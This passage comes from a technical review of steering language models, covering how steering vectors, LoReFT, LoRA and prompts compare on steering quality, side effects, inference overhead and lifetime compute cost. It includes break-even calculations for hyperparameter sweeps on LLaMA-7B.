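Tuned learning rates may not carry over to a new layer or model. Bao and colleagues describe the tuning as one-off for a certain layer of a model, and they ran a separate search for each of their three models. Repeating the 192-configuration grid on three concepts would take about 14 hours of training on a model the size of Gemma-2-2B with the ordinary objective, and up to 77 hours with the preference objective, not counting generation and judging. The grid for Qwen2.5-32B is twice as large because it includes two batch sizes. Vectors trained for an old model don't count toward the break-even point for a new one, so a company that replaces its model often may never reach it. Anyone who works on the same layer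 of the same model as the paper can copy the published settings and skip the search.

The older method doesn't transfer without retuning either. On Qwen2.5-32B, it scored about 0.41 with the ordinary objective when training sampled strengths from 60 to 600, and 0.80 when training sampled them from 20 to 200.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) divides the work of steering into one-time training, setup for each concept, and overhead for each token. Joint training moves work from per-concept setup to one-time training. *HyperSteer* goes further by training a second network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept. Its training compute per concept falls as the number of concepts rises from 10 to 16,000, and ends up below that of a separately trained ReFT-r1 vector. The second network is the size of a language model, with about 2.6 billion parameters for Gemma-2-2B, so this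 approach makes sense only for a very long list of concepts.

### Which tokens to edit

A prompt-only vector, like LoReFT, adds no work during decoding, but the user has to choose which positions to edit. The calculation with 55 vectors is for full-sequence vectors, so it leaves out this choice.

Bao and colleagues compared full-sequence vectors with ten prompt-only options, using ten concepts and three random seeds. This comparison takes 11 × 10 × 3 = 330 vectors per model for each combination of the other settings. The table shows each option's best overall score (out of 2) across the grid.

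| Tokens edited | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| First 4 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Last 4 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| First 1 and last 1 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| First 2 and last 2 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| First 4 and last 4 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.13 |

Editing the whole prompt made the concept most prominent but scored poorly overall because the answers drifted from the instruction. On Gemma-2-9B, editing both ends of the prompt clearly beat editing one end. The same was true on Qwen with four or eight tokens, but with two tokens, editing only the end of the prompt did just as well (1.11, compared with 1.10 for both ends). When both ends were edited, scores for two, four and eight tokens differed by only 0.01 to 0.06, which could come from picking the best score in each grid. The researchers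 recommend editing the first two and last two tokens for any model. If that holds, later users can skip the search over positions. Otherwise, trying the nine options that edit a fixed number of tokens would raise the number of configurations from 192 to 1,728.

When trained on one concept, a rank-1 LoReFT edit and a prompt-only vector had almost identical losses at every step, and their final directions had a cosine similarity above 0.96. The blog post *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* (Bao, 2026) explains this surprising similarity by noting that the tokens at both ends of a prompt are mostly formatting markers for whose turn it is, and are the same in every prompt. LoReFT's edit depends on the hidden state, but the hidden state at these positions barely changes from prompt to prompt. LoReFT has about twice as many parameters as the vector, but the extra ones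 therefore had little effect.

Other studies also suggest that steering every token is often unnecessary. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, applied existing steering directions to a short span of tokens starting at the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, steering even a single token often kept much of the effect of full steering and did less damage to general ability. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), steering only the prompt with an autonomy vector kept 84% and 60% of the effect on two measures, while steering only the generated tokens had no detectable effect. This test used one model, which passes information forward partly through a recurrent state, so the result may not apply to ordinary transformers.

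Changing the steered positions also means searching for a strength again. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used a maximum strength of 3 on a Gemma model when steering all tokens and 50 when steering only the last prompt token. On a LLaMA model, the limits were 3 and 80. A user who changes the positions but keeps the old list of strengths could easily conclude that the new positions don't work. Joint training avoids this problem, though its learning rates may need retuning.

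### Steering scores

The main test used 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen. In the preference rows, the older method uses the full RePS objective, while joint training uses only the half that rewards steering towards the concept.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Ordinary objective: full sequence, selected strength | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
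| Ordinary objective: full sequence, joint training | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Ordinary objective: prompt-only, joint training | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Preference objective: full sequence, selected strength | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Preference objective: full sequence, joint training | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Preference objective: prompt-only, joint training | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

Prompt-only vectors score higher than full-sequence vectors in every comparison. They also score higher than prompting on the smallest model, but clearly lower on Gemma-2-9B. On Qwen, the better prompt-only vectors score 0.04 above prompting, a difference of about one standard error.

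Joint training improves full-sequence vectors in five of six comparisons. The exception is the preference objective on Gemma-2-9B, where the score falls from 0.892 to 0.886. Bao and colleagues reran the older method in that setting and found that its score depended heavily on which five instructions they used to choose the steering strength. Across ten random splits, the score ranged from 0.831 to 0.906 and averaged 0.877. The drop is therefore well within the noise, as are some of the small gains.

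The rerun also suggests that choosing the strength on only five instructions lowers the older method's score. When the researchers chose the strength on all ten instructions and scored it on the same ten, the average rose from 0.877 to 1.022. Luck inflates that figure, but a longer selection would probably still narrow joint training's lead in quality. The older method would then need even more computation than joint training.

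The gains are largest on Qwen, where no published baseline existed and the researchers tuned the older method themselves. They acknowledge that their settings may not be the best.

### General ability

A vector that puts a concept into every answer can also damage unrelated skills. Bao and colleagues tested this with 50 concepts on a short version of GSM8K. They also rewrote AxBench's instructions to tell the model to avoid the concept, and measured how well each method still steered. The results below are for the ordinary objective.

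| Method | Maths accuracy: 2B, 9B, 32B | Steering score against contrary instructions: 2B, 9B, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0, 93.0, 97.0 | – |
| Prompting | 61.0, 88.6, 93.4 | 0.10, 0.08, 0.13 |
| Full sequence | 10.7, 8.6, 6.6 | 0.59, 0.79, 0.91 |
| Full sequence, half strength | 33.6, 75.2, 82.0 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 |
| Prompt-only | 50.5, 68.4, 78.2 | 0.43, 0.58, 0.71 |

Full-sequence vectors nearly wipe out the models' ability to solve the problems, while prompt-only vectors cost 19 to 29 points. Halving the strength of a full-sequence vector restores more accuracy than prompt-only steering does on the two larger models, but it leaves the vector almost unable to resist contrary instructions. Prompt-only vectors offer a better compromise for users who need both. Prompting does the least damage to maths and has almost no resistance. (The scoring makes the damage look somewhat worse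 than it is. A model steered towards code sometimes wrote a correct program instead of the answer, and this counted as wrong.)

The maths prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, compared with about 20 in the main test, and the four-token edit worked poorly on them in the smaller models. Prompt-only vectors scored 0.36 for steering on Gemma-2-2B and 0.49 on Gemma-2-9B, while full-sequence vectors scored 0.66 and 0.64. On Qwen, prompt-only vectors did better, scoring 1.04 against 0.75. Anyone steering a small model on long documents would have to recheck the shared settings and might need another search.

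## Inference overhead of vectors, adapters and prompts

Serving overhead recurs with every request, while a search or a training run happens once. The overhead depends on which tokens a method acts on and whether the user can merge the change into the model's weights, neither of which is reflected in the trainable-parameter count.

### What each method adds

The figures below are for LLaMA-7B with two bytes per value. Generating one token takes about 13.5 billion FLOPs, two for each parameter, plus about 0.5 million for every earlier token that attention reads from the KV cache.

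| Method | Extra memory | Extra FLOPs in prefill | Extra FLOPs per generated token | Share of 13.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, merged | none | none | none | 0 |
| LoRA, unmerged, rank 32 | 112 MB | 112 million per prompt token | 112 million | 0.83% |
| One vector at every token | 8 KB | 4,096 per prompt token | 4,096 | 0.00003% |
| LoReFT, rank 8, 32 layers, 22 positions | 4 MB | 140 million in total | none | 0 |
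| Steering prompt of 100 tokens | 52 MB | 1.35 trillion in total | 52 million | 0.39% |

To switch between behaviours, an operator can keep LoRA's matrices separate from the weights. This adds one multiplication and one addition per token for each of the 56 million values, in total about twice the decoding work that a 100-token prompt adds.

LoReFT's edits can't be merged into the model's weights, because they apply at only a few token positions, while a weight matrix applies to every token. A vector added at every token, however, is equivalent to a bias term at the end of a layer, so a user could build it into the model if the software supports biases there.

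The table assumes 22 edited positions, the maximum in *ReFT*'s search grid. Editing them takes about 1% of the compute needed to process a single token, regardless of prompt length.

For a steering prompt, which comes before the user's own text, the model stores a key and a value for each of the 100 tokens at each of 32 layers. That makes 6,400 vectors of width 4,096, or 52 MB. For each generated token, attention compares the query with 100 extra keys and averages 100 extra values, which takes 4 × 4,096 × 100 × 32 = 52.4 million FLOPs. (Llama-3.1-8B shares each key and value among four attention heads, so the same prompt would take up only 13 MB there, but the FLOPs would be about the same.)

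Processing a steering prompt takes far more compute than attending to it later. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* gives an example in which a 100-token steering prompt before a 20-token instruction accounts for 83.57% of the prefill FLOPs. With 16,000 tokens of user text, its share falls to 0.77%. Because the steering prompt comes first, its keys and values don't depend on the user's text, so a server can often compute them once and reuse them for later requests.

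Bao and colleagues also calculate that their prompt-only vectors take 1/37 of the compute of full-sequence vectors when the prompt has 20 tokens and the answer has 128. The ratio is correct, since prompt-only vectors edit 4 tokens instead of 148. But the difference is only about 590,000 FLOPs, and the whole request takes 2 trillion.

### Wu's comparison with prompting

Zhengxuan Wu (2025), in the post *On representation steering*, argues that papers overstate the efficiency of steering compared with prompting. Wu develops these methods and is first author on *ReFT* and *AxBench*. Wu says that a steering prompt adds negligible overhead in a long context, while vectors and adapters still require extra files and integration work.

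The argument is reasonable, but the numbers behind it contain three kinds of error:

- The formula for the KV cache uses a key width and a value width of 64, as if each layer had one narrow attention head. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads of width 128, so it stores 8,192 values per token and layer instead of 128.
- The base cost is 4*H*² FLOPs per layer, where *H* is the model's width. The correct figure is about 24*H*², because each weight needs a multiplication and an addition, and because the feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the weights.
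- The post's table doesn't follow from its formula, and the text disagrees with the table. For a 50-token prompt in a context of about 16,000 tokens, the text gives an overhead of 0.0001% and the table gives 0.008%.

The next table recalculates the share of decoding compute that a 100-token steering prompt takes up.

| Total context | Wu's table | Wu's formula | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 0.39% | 0.029% | 0.38% |
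| 4,096 tokens | 0.06% | 0.028% | 0.34% |
| 16,384 tokens | 0.016% | 0.027% | 0.24% |

The formula underestimates the compute for attending to the prompt by a factor of 85 and the base compute by a factor of six. These errors partly cancel, so it understates the overhead about 14-fold. The overhead also shrinks more slowly as the context grows than it does in Wu's table, because most of the compute doesn't depend on context length. Attention to earlier tokens doesn't match the other 13.5 billion FLOPs until the context is about 26,000 tokens long.

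Wu concludes that a prompt of 50 to 400 tokens adds less than 0.06% to compute or cache memory once the context exceeds 4,000 tokens. However, recalculating the overhead at 4,096 tokens gives 0.17% to 1.3% for compute and 1.2% to 9.8% for cache memory.

The corrections also increase the vector's advantage. Wu's figures put the prompt's memory overhead at about 100 times the vector's, but the true ratio is 6,400. The compute ratio is 12,800. Even so, at a context of 4,096 tokens, replacing a 100-token prompt with a vector saves only about a third of a percent of the compute per generated token. Wu is right that lower overhead is a weak reason to prefer steering.

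Memory is a better reason to replace a prompt with a vector, because the cache limits how many requests a GPU can handle at once. On an 80 GB GPU, LLaMA-7B's weights leave about 66 GB for caches. If each request has 1,000 tokens, including a 100-token steering prompt, about 126 requests fit. Replacing the prompt with a vector makes room for about 140. If all the requests use the same prompt, a server that stores the prompt's cache only once gets nearly the same benefit without a vector.

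Wu's figures for LoRA are also too low for typical use because they assume one rank-8 update at a single layer, which adds 0.003% to compute. The LoRA in the first table has over 800 times as many values as that update. However, Wu's comparison leaves out the option of merging LoRA into the model's weights, which removes the overhead.

### 0.05 seconds for two million FLOPs

Compute only roughly predicts generation time. An appendix to *ReFT* reports how long LLaMA-7B took to generate 256 tokens with and without LoReFT. The researchers used untrained edits, since text quality doesn't affect speed, and varied the rank, the number of layers and the number of positions. Higher ranks and more layers increased the delay. Rank-8 edits at 10 layers, all on the last prompt token, added about 0.05 seconds.

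Those ten edits take about 2 million FLOPs, which a GPU running at 100 trillion FLOPs per second would finish in 20 nanoseconds. The measured delay is 2.5 million times as long, but still short compared with the time needed to generate the whole answer. If the model generated 40 tokens per second, which is a guess, 256 tokens would take 6.4 seconds and LoReFT would add 0.8%.

*The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn et al., 2023) explains why small operations can take so long. A deep learning framework such as PyTorch runs on the CPU and sends operations to the GPU. Each operation takes roughly the same time to send, however little arithmetic it involves. If the GPU finishes its work before the next operation arrives, it sits idle, and the total time depends on the number of operations rather than FLOPs.

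The researchers measured this mainly on BERT-Base, a small text model, and ResNet-50, an image model. With small inputs, latency stayed the same as the batch grew. Making the layers wider didn't slow the model down either, but adding layers did, because each added operation had to be sent separately. At a batch size of 1, two systems that compile the model and combine its operations were on average 34% and 71% faster than PyTorch. With large batches, the difference almost disappeared.

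A steering edit inserts tiny operations between layers, so it probably affects latency more like extra depth than extra width. The effect should be smaller in a 7-billion-parameter model than in BERT-Base, since larger operations keep the GPU busier. Sending the operations for ten edits to the GPU also seems too quick to explain the full 0.05-second delay. Another possible cause is that the software checks for edits at every decoding step, even with nothing to edit. Ten checks at each of 256 steps would account for the whole delay if each check took 20 microseconds.

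CUDA graphs can reduce this overhead by recording a sequence of GPU operations and replaying it as a single operation. They require fixed input shapes and a fixed order of operations. Steering code that selects during generation which tokens to edit may break these requirements, and the server then loses the speed-up for the whole model.

### Steering in vLLM

In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) added steering to vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 28 layers. The software added vectors of zeros at every token, so steered and unsteered answers had the same length. The table shows how much steering reduced the number of tokens per second.

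| Steering | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector at one layer | 10.6% | 13.6% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| One vector at every layer | 21.3% | 16.2% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Three vectors at every layer | 34.4% | 23.0% | 18.9% | 9.4% |

A single vector adds less than 0.0001% to this model's FLOPs but reduced its speed by 4% to 14%. Steering all 28 layers instead of one took 28 times as many additions but at most doubled the slowdown, so much of the delay seems to come from the steering software around the layers rather than the additions.

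The framework probably slowed even the unsteered model. It took about 15 milliseconds per token for a single request, although the GPU should need only about 4 milliseconds to read the model's 3 GB of weights. The same delay would be a larger percentage of a better-optimised baseline's time per token.

Other measurements found less overhead:

- *Beyond Steering Vector* reports negligible extra latency for fixed vectors on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Its own method runs an additional network at each token. Its authors expect that to add 25% to 30% on the smaller model even after optimisation.
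- *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps. Contrastive vectors increased generation time by 0% to 3%. Steering through a sparse autoencoder increased it by 5% to 51%, with the largest increase on a model that used few, fast steps.
- *Dr. No* (2026) used an autoencoder to make a vision-language model abstain from questions it couldn't answer. Steering added 8 milliseconds to 839, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The autoencoder also took up 0.5 GiB of GPU memory, which a stored vector would not.

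These tests used different models and software, so they don't contradict the vLLM results. A fixed delay matters less when the rest of generation is slow.

The choice of software can affect inference speed far more than the vector does. Xu and colleagues report that, on long batches with steering at every layer, EasySteer generated 7,074 tokens per second, compared with 653 for pyreft and 317 for repeng, two research libraries built on Hugging Face's Transformers. EasySteer was thus 10.8 times as fast as pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng.

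Most of that advantage comes from vLLM's continuous batching, which adds and removes requests at every decoding step. The other libraries used fixed batches, and *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) warns that throughput under continuous and fixed batching is not comparable. For single requests, EasySteer was only 1.6 to 2 times as fast as the other libraries. Still, the other libraries' slower results show how much speed an operator could lose by moving from vLLM to a research library just to use steering.

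### Batches that mix behaviours

A server saves time by processing many requests together, because it reads the model's weights once for the whole batch. Vectors, adapters and prompts differ in how easily they allow batching when each customer wants a different behaviour.

Prompts need no special support from the server, since they are just text. Vectors are also simple in principle, because the server can keep one vector per request and add each to the matching rows of the batch, with a zero vector for unsteered requests. Unmerged LoRA requires separate matrix multiplications for each behaviour in the batch. LoReFT does too, but only during prefill. Merged LoRA can't mix behaviours in one batch, because each behaviour has its own copy of the weights.

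Storing a thousand behaviours takes 8 MB of memory as vectors, about 4 GB as LoReFT edits and 112 GB as LoRA matrices. Caches for a thousand different 100-token prompts would take 52 GB, although the server could store only the text and process it again for each request.

The three-vector test in EasySteer doesn't measure the overhead of mixing requests that use different vectors, because every request received the same three. The closest measurement is for a different technique, in which models keep learning while they process a request, so each request has its own changing state (*RW-TTT*, 2026). For a single request, the extra work added a median of 1.4% to the running time. When the server handled eight requests one after another to keep their states apart, it generated 29.5 tokens per second, compared with 226 when it grouped them safely.

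Steering vectors don't change during a request, so they should be easier to batch. Still, the result suggests that an operator could lose much more by giving up batching than by adding the edits. Servers also often split each layer of a large model across several GPUs, and *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two open-source steering libraries, llm-steer and steering-vectors, don't yet support this at scale.

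### Lower quality as a serving cost

If steering makes some answers unusable, the server has to generate them again. When a fraction *f* of answers fail, each request needs 1/(1 − *f*) attempts on average. Suppose a vector replaces a 100-token prompt that never spoils an answer and whose cache the server reuses. The vector then loses its compute advantage if it spoils about one answer in 250. If the server instead has to reread the prompt for every request, a 20-token instruction adds about 68% to the compute for a 128-token answer, and the vector could spoil up to 40% of answers before losing its advantage.

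In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much 23 methods damage the output of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They measured the strength of the concept and used eleven measures of side effects, including fluency, relevance to the instruction, knowledge, maths, social bias and unsafe answers. They scaled each side-effect measure by its possible range and averaged the eleven losses.

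On both models, any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects on average. One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, trains vectors for all layers and varies their strength from token to token. On the two models, it raised concept expression by 1.20 and 1.30 points out of 2 and worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 11% and 12% of their ranges.

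The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B on 50 concepts. All scores are out of 2, and the losses compare steered answers with unsteered ones. The training data was in English, and the other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept expression, English | Loss of relevance: English, others | Loss of fluency: English, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 |
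| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30, 0.47 | 0.03, 0.06 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42, 0.57 | 0.04, 0.10 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 |
| RePS vector | 0.92 | 0.48, 0.82 | 0.17, 0.43 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 |

The RePS vector expresses the concept about as strongly as the prompt does, but it reduces relevance in English more than four times as much. It also makes the text noticeably less fluent, especially in other languages, so an operator who tests a vector only in English could underestimate how much it degrades the text.

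A larger search over strengths and layers might improve the vectors' results. Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method for all concepts, whereas AxBench chose one for each concept. They also applied every single-layer method at layer 20 on both models. Their average gives all eleven side effects equal weight, which won't suit every use. They point out that adjustable strength is still an advantage, because users who accept the side effects can push a concept further than a prompt does.

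Reducing the computation needed for steering can also reduce its quality. KV cache steering edits the stored keys and values once, after the prompt, so it needs no edits during decoding. When Bao and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-32B, it scored 0.180 on ten concepts, compared with 0.919 for a full-sequence vector in their main test. They used strengths from earlier work instead of searching for new ones, so the method may be able to score higher.

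Steering can also reduce generation time by making answers shorter. Xu and colleagues report that steering a reasoning model away from overthinking improved its accuracy and cut token use by 40%. Even with the 4% to 14% slowdown they measured for one vector, generation would take roughly a third less time.

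## Several cost measures applied to the same task

A user can give a 7-billion-parameter model the same behaviour with a prompt, a steering vector or a LoRA adapter (a finished set of LoRA matrices). Which one costs least depends on the measure, and there are at least five candidates:

- the number of parameters the finished method keeps
- the FLOPs of the final training run
- the total FLOPs, including the search and the making of training data
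- the score a method reaches at each size of tuning budget
- the lifetime cost per query, which spreads the one-time work over all queries and adds the cost of serving

### The Green AI product

Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, proposed a simple estimate of what a machine-learning result costs:

Cost(*R*) ∝ *E* × *D* × *H*

*E* is the cost of processing one example, *D* is the number of training examples, and *H* is the number of experiments run to choose the settings. Doubling *H* therefore raises the cost as much as doubling *D*. In one of the paper's examples of a large *H*, DeepMind researchers tried 1,500 configurations of an LSTM, an older type of language model, and matched the best results of the time. Testing as many configurations of every rival model would have been prohibitively expensive.

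Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the formula ignores the number of epochs and that some trials take more computation per example than others. It also assumes that every trial repeats the training, but a contrastive vector doesn't need to be rebuilt for each trial. A user who builds vectors from 256 answers and then tests 110 configurations on 32 questions has the model write 3,520 answers during the sweep. The formula would count 110 × 256 = 28,160, eight times as many. It also leaves out the computation used for judging and serving.

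*HyperMixer* (2022), which proposes a low-cost alternative to transformers, calls the single figure often ambiguous and considers the three factors separately. Separate figures are also more useful to later users, because someone who copies the published settings can recalculate the cost with an *H* of 1.

### Expected best score after *k* trials

A total cost doesn't tell a user how good a method would be with a smaller search. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend plotting the expected best validation score against the number of trials. If the trials are random draws from the search space, researchers can estimate the whole curve from a search they have already run:

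E[best of *k*] = Σ *v* × (P(*V* ≤ *v*)ᵏ − P(*V* < *v*)ᵏ)

The sum runs over the observed scores *v*, and P(*V* ≤ *v*) is the share of trials that scored *v* or less. The bracketed term is the estimated chance that the best of *k* trials scores exactly *v*.

In an invented example, five prompts score 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68, and LoRA with five random learning rates scores 20, 40, 60, 68 and 78. Four of the five LoRA trials scored below 78, so if two trials are drawn at random with replacement, the chance that the better one scores 78 is 1 − (4/5)² = 9/25. The chances that it scores 68, 60, 40 or 20 are 7/25, 5/25, 3/25 and 1/25, so the expected best score is 64.7.

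Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Their correction averages the best score over all sets of *k* different trials. Five trials form ten pairs, four of which include the 78, so the chance of drawing it rises from 9/25 to 4/10.

| Trials | Prompt, original formula | LoRA, original formula | Prompt, corrected | LoRA, corrected |
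|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 64.0 | 53.2 |
| 2 | 65.6 | 64.7 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| 3 | 66.4 | 69.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| 5 | 67.2 | 73.9 | 68.0 | 78.0 |

The prompt is better for someone who can run only one trial, and LoRA is better for someone who can run three. At two trials, the formulas give different rankings. Tang and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulations based on real text classifiers. Applied to 25 trials, the original formula ranked the wrong network first on average for budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

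The correction is also useful for grids. Hundia and colleagues recovered a median of 97% of the best gain with 15 of 110 steered runs. A natural baseline is the expected best gain from 15 configurations drawn at random from the same 110, which the corrected formula gives without new runs.

#### Trials of different sizes

Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression with a convolutional neural network on a sentiment task. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for up to 10 trials, and the network did better after that. But one trial took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the network, on different processors, so 250 trials of logistic regression would take as long as 10 of the network.

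Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, multiply the number of trials by the average cost of a trial, for example in FLOPs. They also add confidence bands, because curves without them can mislead. In their example, two samples of 25 trials led to opposite conclusions about whether an LSTM ever overtakes a simpler network. They tentatively grade the evidence for a difference by how the bands compare over a nontrivial part of the curve. The evidence is weak if only one method's band excludes the other's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other method's curve, and strong if the bands don't overlap.

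How fast the curve rises depends on how many settings matter. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, derive a formula for the scores that random search finds near the best configuration. If the effective number of settings is γ and scores don't vary between seeds, the formula implies that the gap to the best possible score after *k* trials shrinks roughly in proportion to *k*^(−2/γ). Doubling the number of trials then cuts the gap by 75% when γ is 1, by 50% when γ is 2, and by 29% when γ is 4. The full formula, which allows for noise, fitted the results well on three tasks with 1,024 training runs each. None of the tasks involved steering, where a choice between discrete layers may behave differently.

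All these curves use validation scores, which can keep rising after true quality stops improving. *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning* (Agbaria, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, reports 480 searches of 30 trials each on four small models. The gap between validation and test accuracy tended to widen as the search went on. In every setup, some searches replaced a good configuration with one that did worse on the test set. Plotting the chosen configuration's test score as the search proceeds would reveal this, provided the researcher doesn't use the test scores to choose.

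### Lifetime cost

Neither the product nor the curve includes what happens after the search. A fuller account is

lifetime cost = shared cost + behaviours × (data + search + training) + queries × serving cost

The shared cost covers anything that serves every behaviour, such as a sparse autoencoder or a search for common training settings. The lifetime cost per query is the total divided by the number of queries.

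Some methods mainly move work from one term to another. For example, the joint training in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* replaces a separate search for each behaviour with one larger shared search.

The serving term is large for popular products. Dehghani and colleagues cite 2019 estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that 80% to 90% of machine-learning workload is inference. They add that training matters more for systems that need frequent retraining, for example because new data keeps arriving. Each retraining repeats some or all of the bracketed terms in the formula.

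### A prompt, a vector and LoRA on LLaMA-7B

The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- LLaMA-7B takes 13.5 billion FLOPs per token to run and 27 billion to train with LoRA.
- Every answer has 256 tokens. The figures leave out the reading of questions and of the system prompts used to make training data. They count attention to earlier tokens only for the steering prompt.
- The steering prompt has 100 tokens. The user tries five wordings on 32 questions.
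- The contrastive vector comes from 256 answers, which the model writes and then reads once more to produce the hidden states. The user sweeps 110 configurations on 32 questions, and the chosen vector acts on every token.
- LoRA has rank 32 on five matrices in each layer and trains for three epochs. The user tries five learning rates, tests each on 32 questions and keeps the best run. One version trains on 128 answers and the other on 1,000, all written by the model.
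- Judging and people's time are free, and the methods work equally well.

The last assumption favours the vector, because difference-in-means vectors scored far below prompting and LoRA on AxBench. The table gives compute in units of 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

| Measure | Prompt | Contrastive vector | LoRA, 128 examples | LoRA, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable-parameter count | 0 | 0 | 56,098,816 | 56,098,816 |
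| Storage | under 1 KB | 8 KB | 112 MB | 112 MB |
| Making the data | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Search | 0.6 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 83.5 |
| Final run | 0 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 20.7 |
| Total before the first query | 0.6 | 13.9 | 14.3 | 107.7 |

The vector and the prompt have the same number of trainable parameters, and LoRA has 56 million more. There are two LoRA versions with the same parameter count, but one takes 7.5 times as much compute as the other. In the final run, the vector uses a third as many FLOPs as the LoRA version that needs less compute. When the search is included, the vector and that LoRA version are within 3% of each other.

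The near-tie depends on the typical search sizes used here, which are 110 trials for the vector and five for LoRA. A LoRA user who tried 16 learning rates would need about 45 units, while a vector user who tried only the three layers with the highest *d*′ would need 3.4.

The next table adds serving compute, again in units of 10¹⁵ FLOPs. It leaves out the compute for the answers, which is the same for every method.

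| Method | Extra FLOPs per query | 1,000 queries | 100,000 queries | 10 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, reprocessed each time | 1.4 trillion | 1.9 | 136.9 | 13,635 |
| Prompt, KV cache reused | 13 billion | 0.6 | 1.9 | 134.8 |
| Contrastive vector | 1 million | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| LoRA, 128 examples, merged | 0 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| LoRA, 128 examples, unmerged | 29 billion | 14.3 | 17.1 | 301.5 |
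| LoRA, 1,000 examples, merged | 0 | 107.7 | 107.7 | 107.7 |

At 1,000 queries, both prompts are far ahead of the other methods. At 100,000, the cached prompt is still first, but the reprocessed prompt is last. At 10 million, the vector is first and the cached prompt is fourth. At that volume, unmerged LoRA uses more than 20 times as much extra compute as merged LoRA, although both have the same parameters and come from the same training run.

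At 10 million queries, only reprocessing the prompt adds much to the roughly 34,600 units needed to generate the answers. It adds 39%, while unmerged LoRA adds less than 1% and reusing the prompt's cache adds 0.4%.

### When a sweep pays for itself

The break-even point between a sweep and a prompt takes only a few multiplications. The sweep generates

110 × 32 × 256 = 901,120 tokens

which takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. For each query, reprocessing a 100-token prompt takes 1.35 × 10¹² FLOPs, and attending to it during a 256-token answer takes another 1.3 × 10¹⁰. The vector's own serving cost is negligible. The sweep therefore pays for itself after about 9,000 queries.

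If the server reuses the prompt's KV cache, the prompt adds only attention compute to each query, and the break-even point moves to about 900,000 queries. Cache reuse is a server setting unrelated to the vector, but it changes the break-even point by a factor of 100. Adding the compute used to make the vector and subtracting the compute used to search over five prompts moves the break-even points to roughly 10,000 queries without cache reuse and 1 million with it.

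Judging the answers raises the break-even points much further. Suppose the judge is another 7-billion-parameter model that processes 500 tokens for each score, and every answer needs one score for behaviour and one for fluency. The 7,040 scores for the sweep then take 4.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, four times as much as generating the answers. This raises the sweep's break-even points to about 44,000 and 4.4 million queries.

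With the same judge, the vector also no longer ties with LoRA. Five LoRA trials need only 320 scores, so the total before the first query is 16.4 units for the smaller LoRA and 61.5 for the vector. Limiting the sweep to three layers lowers the vector's total to 9.9 and puts it ahead again.

All 7,040 judge scores would cost only about a dollar at the GPT-4o-mini prices paid for AxBench, assuming similar prompt lengths. The dollar cost may matter to a user who rents the judge, and the FLOPs to a researcher comparing methods, but a single ranking shouldn't mix the two.

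Papers on steering rarely report break-even points. *ATTUNE* (2026), on an automatic system that speeds up the training of large models, reports one for its own search. On both models tested, faster training took less than a day to save as many GPU-hours as the tuning had used, and it reached that point at least four times sooner than with any other tuner compared. Readers can judge from this whether the search was worth running, which they could not do from the number of trials alone.

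### The case for and against each measure

| Measure | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters kept | Exact, and the same on any hardware | Unrelated to data, search and most training compute |
| FLOPs of the final run | Anyone can calculate them from the method's description | Leaves out the search, which can take most of the compute |
| Total FLOPs | Covers the whole cost of getting the result the first time | Needs a record of every run, and overstates the cost for people who copy the settings |
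| Score by tuning budget | Makes changes in the ranking visible | Depends on the ranges searched and assumes random trials |
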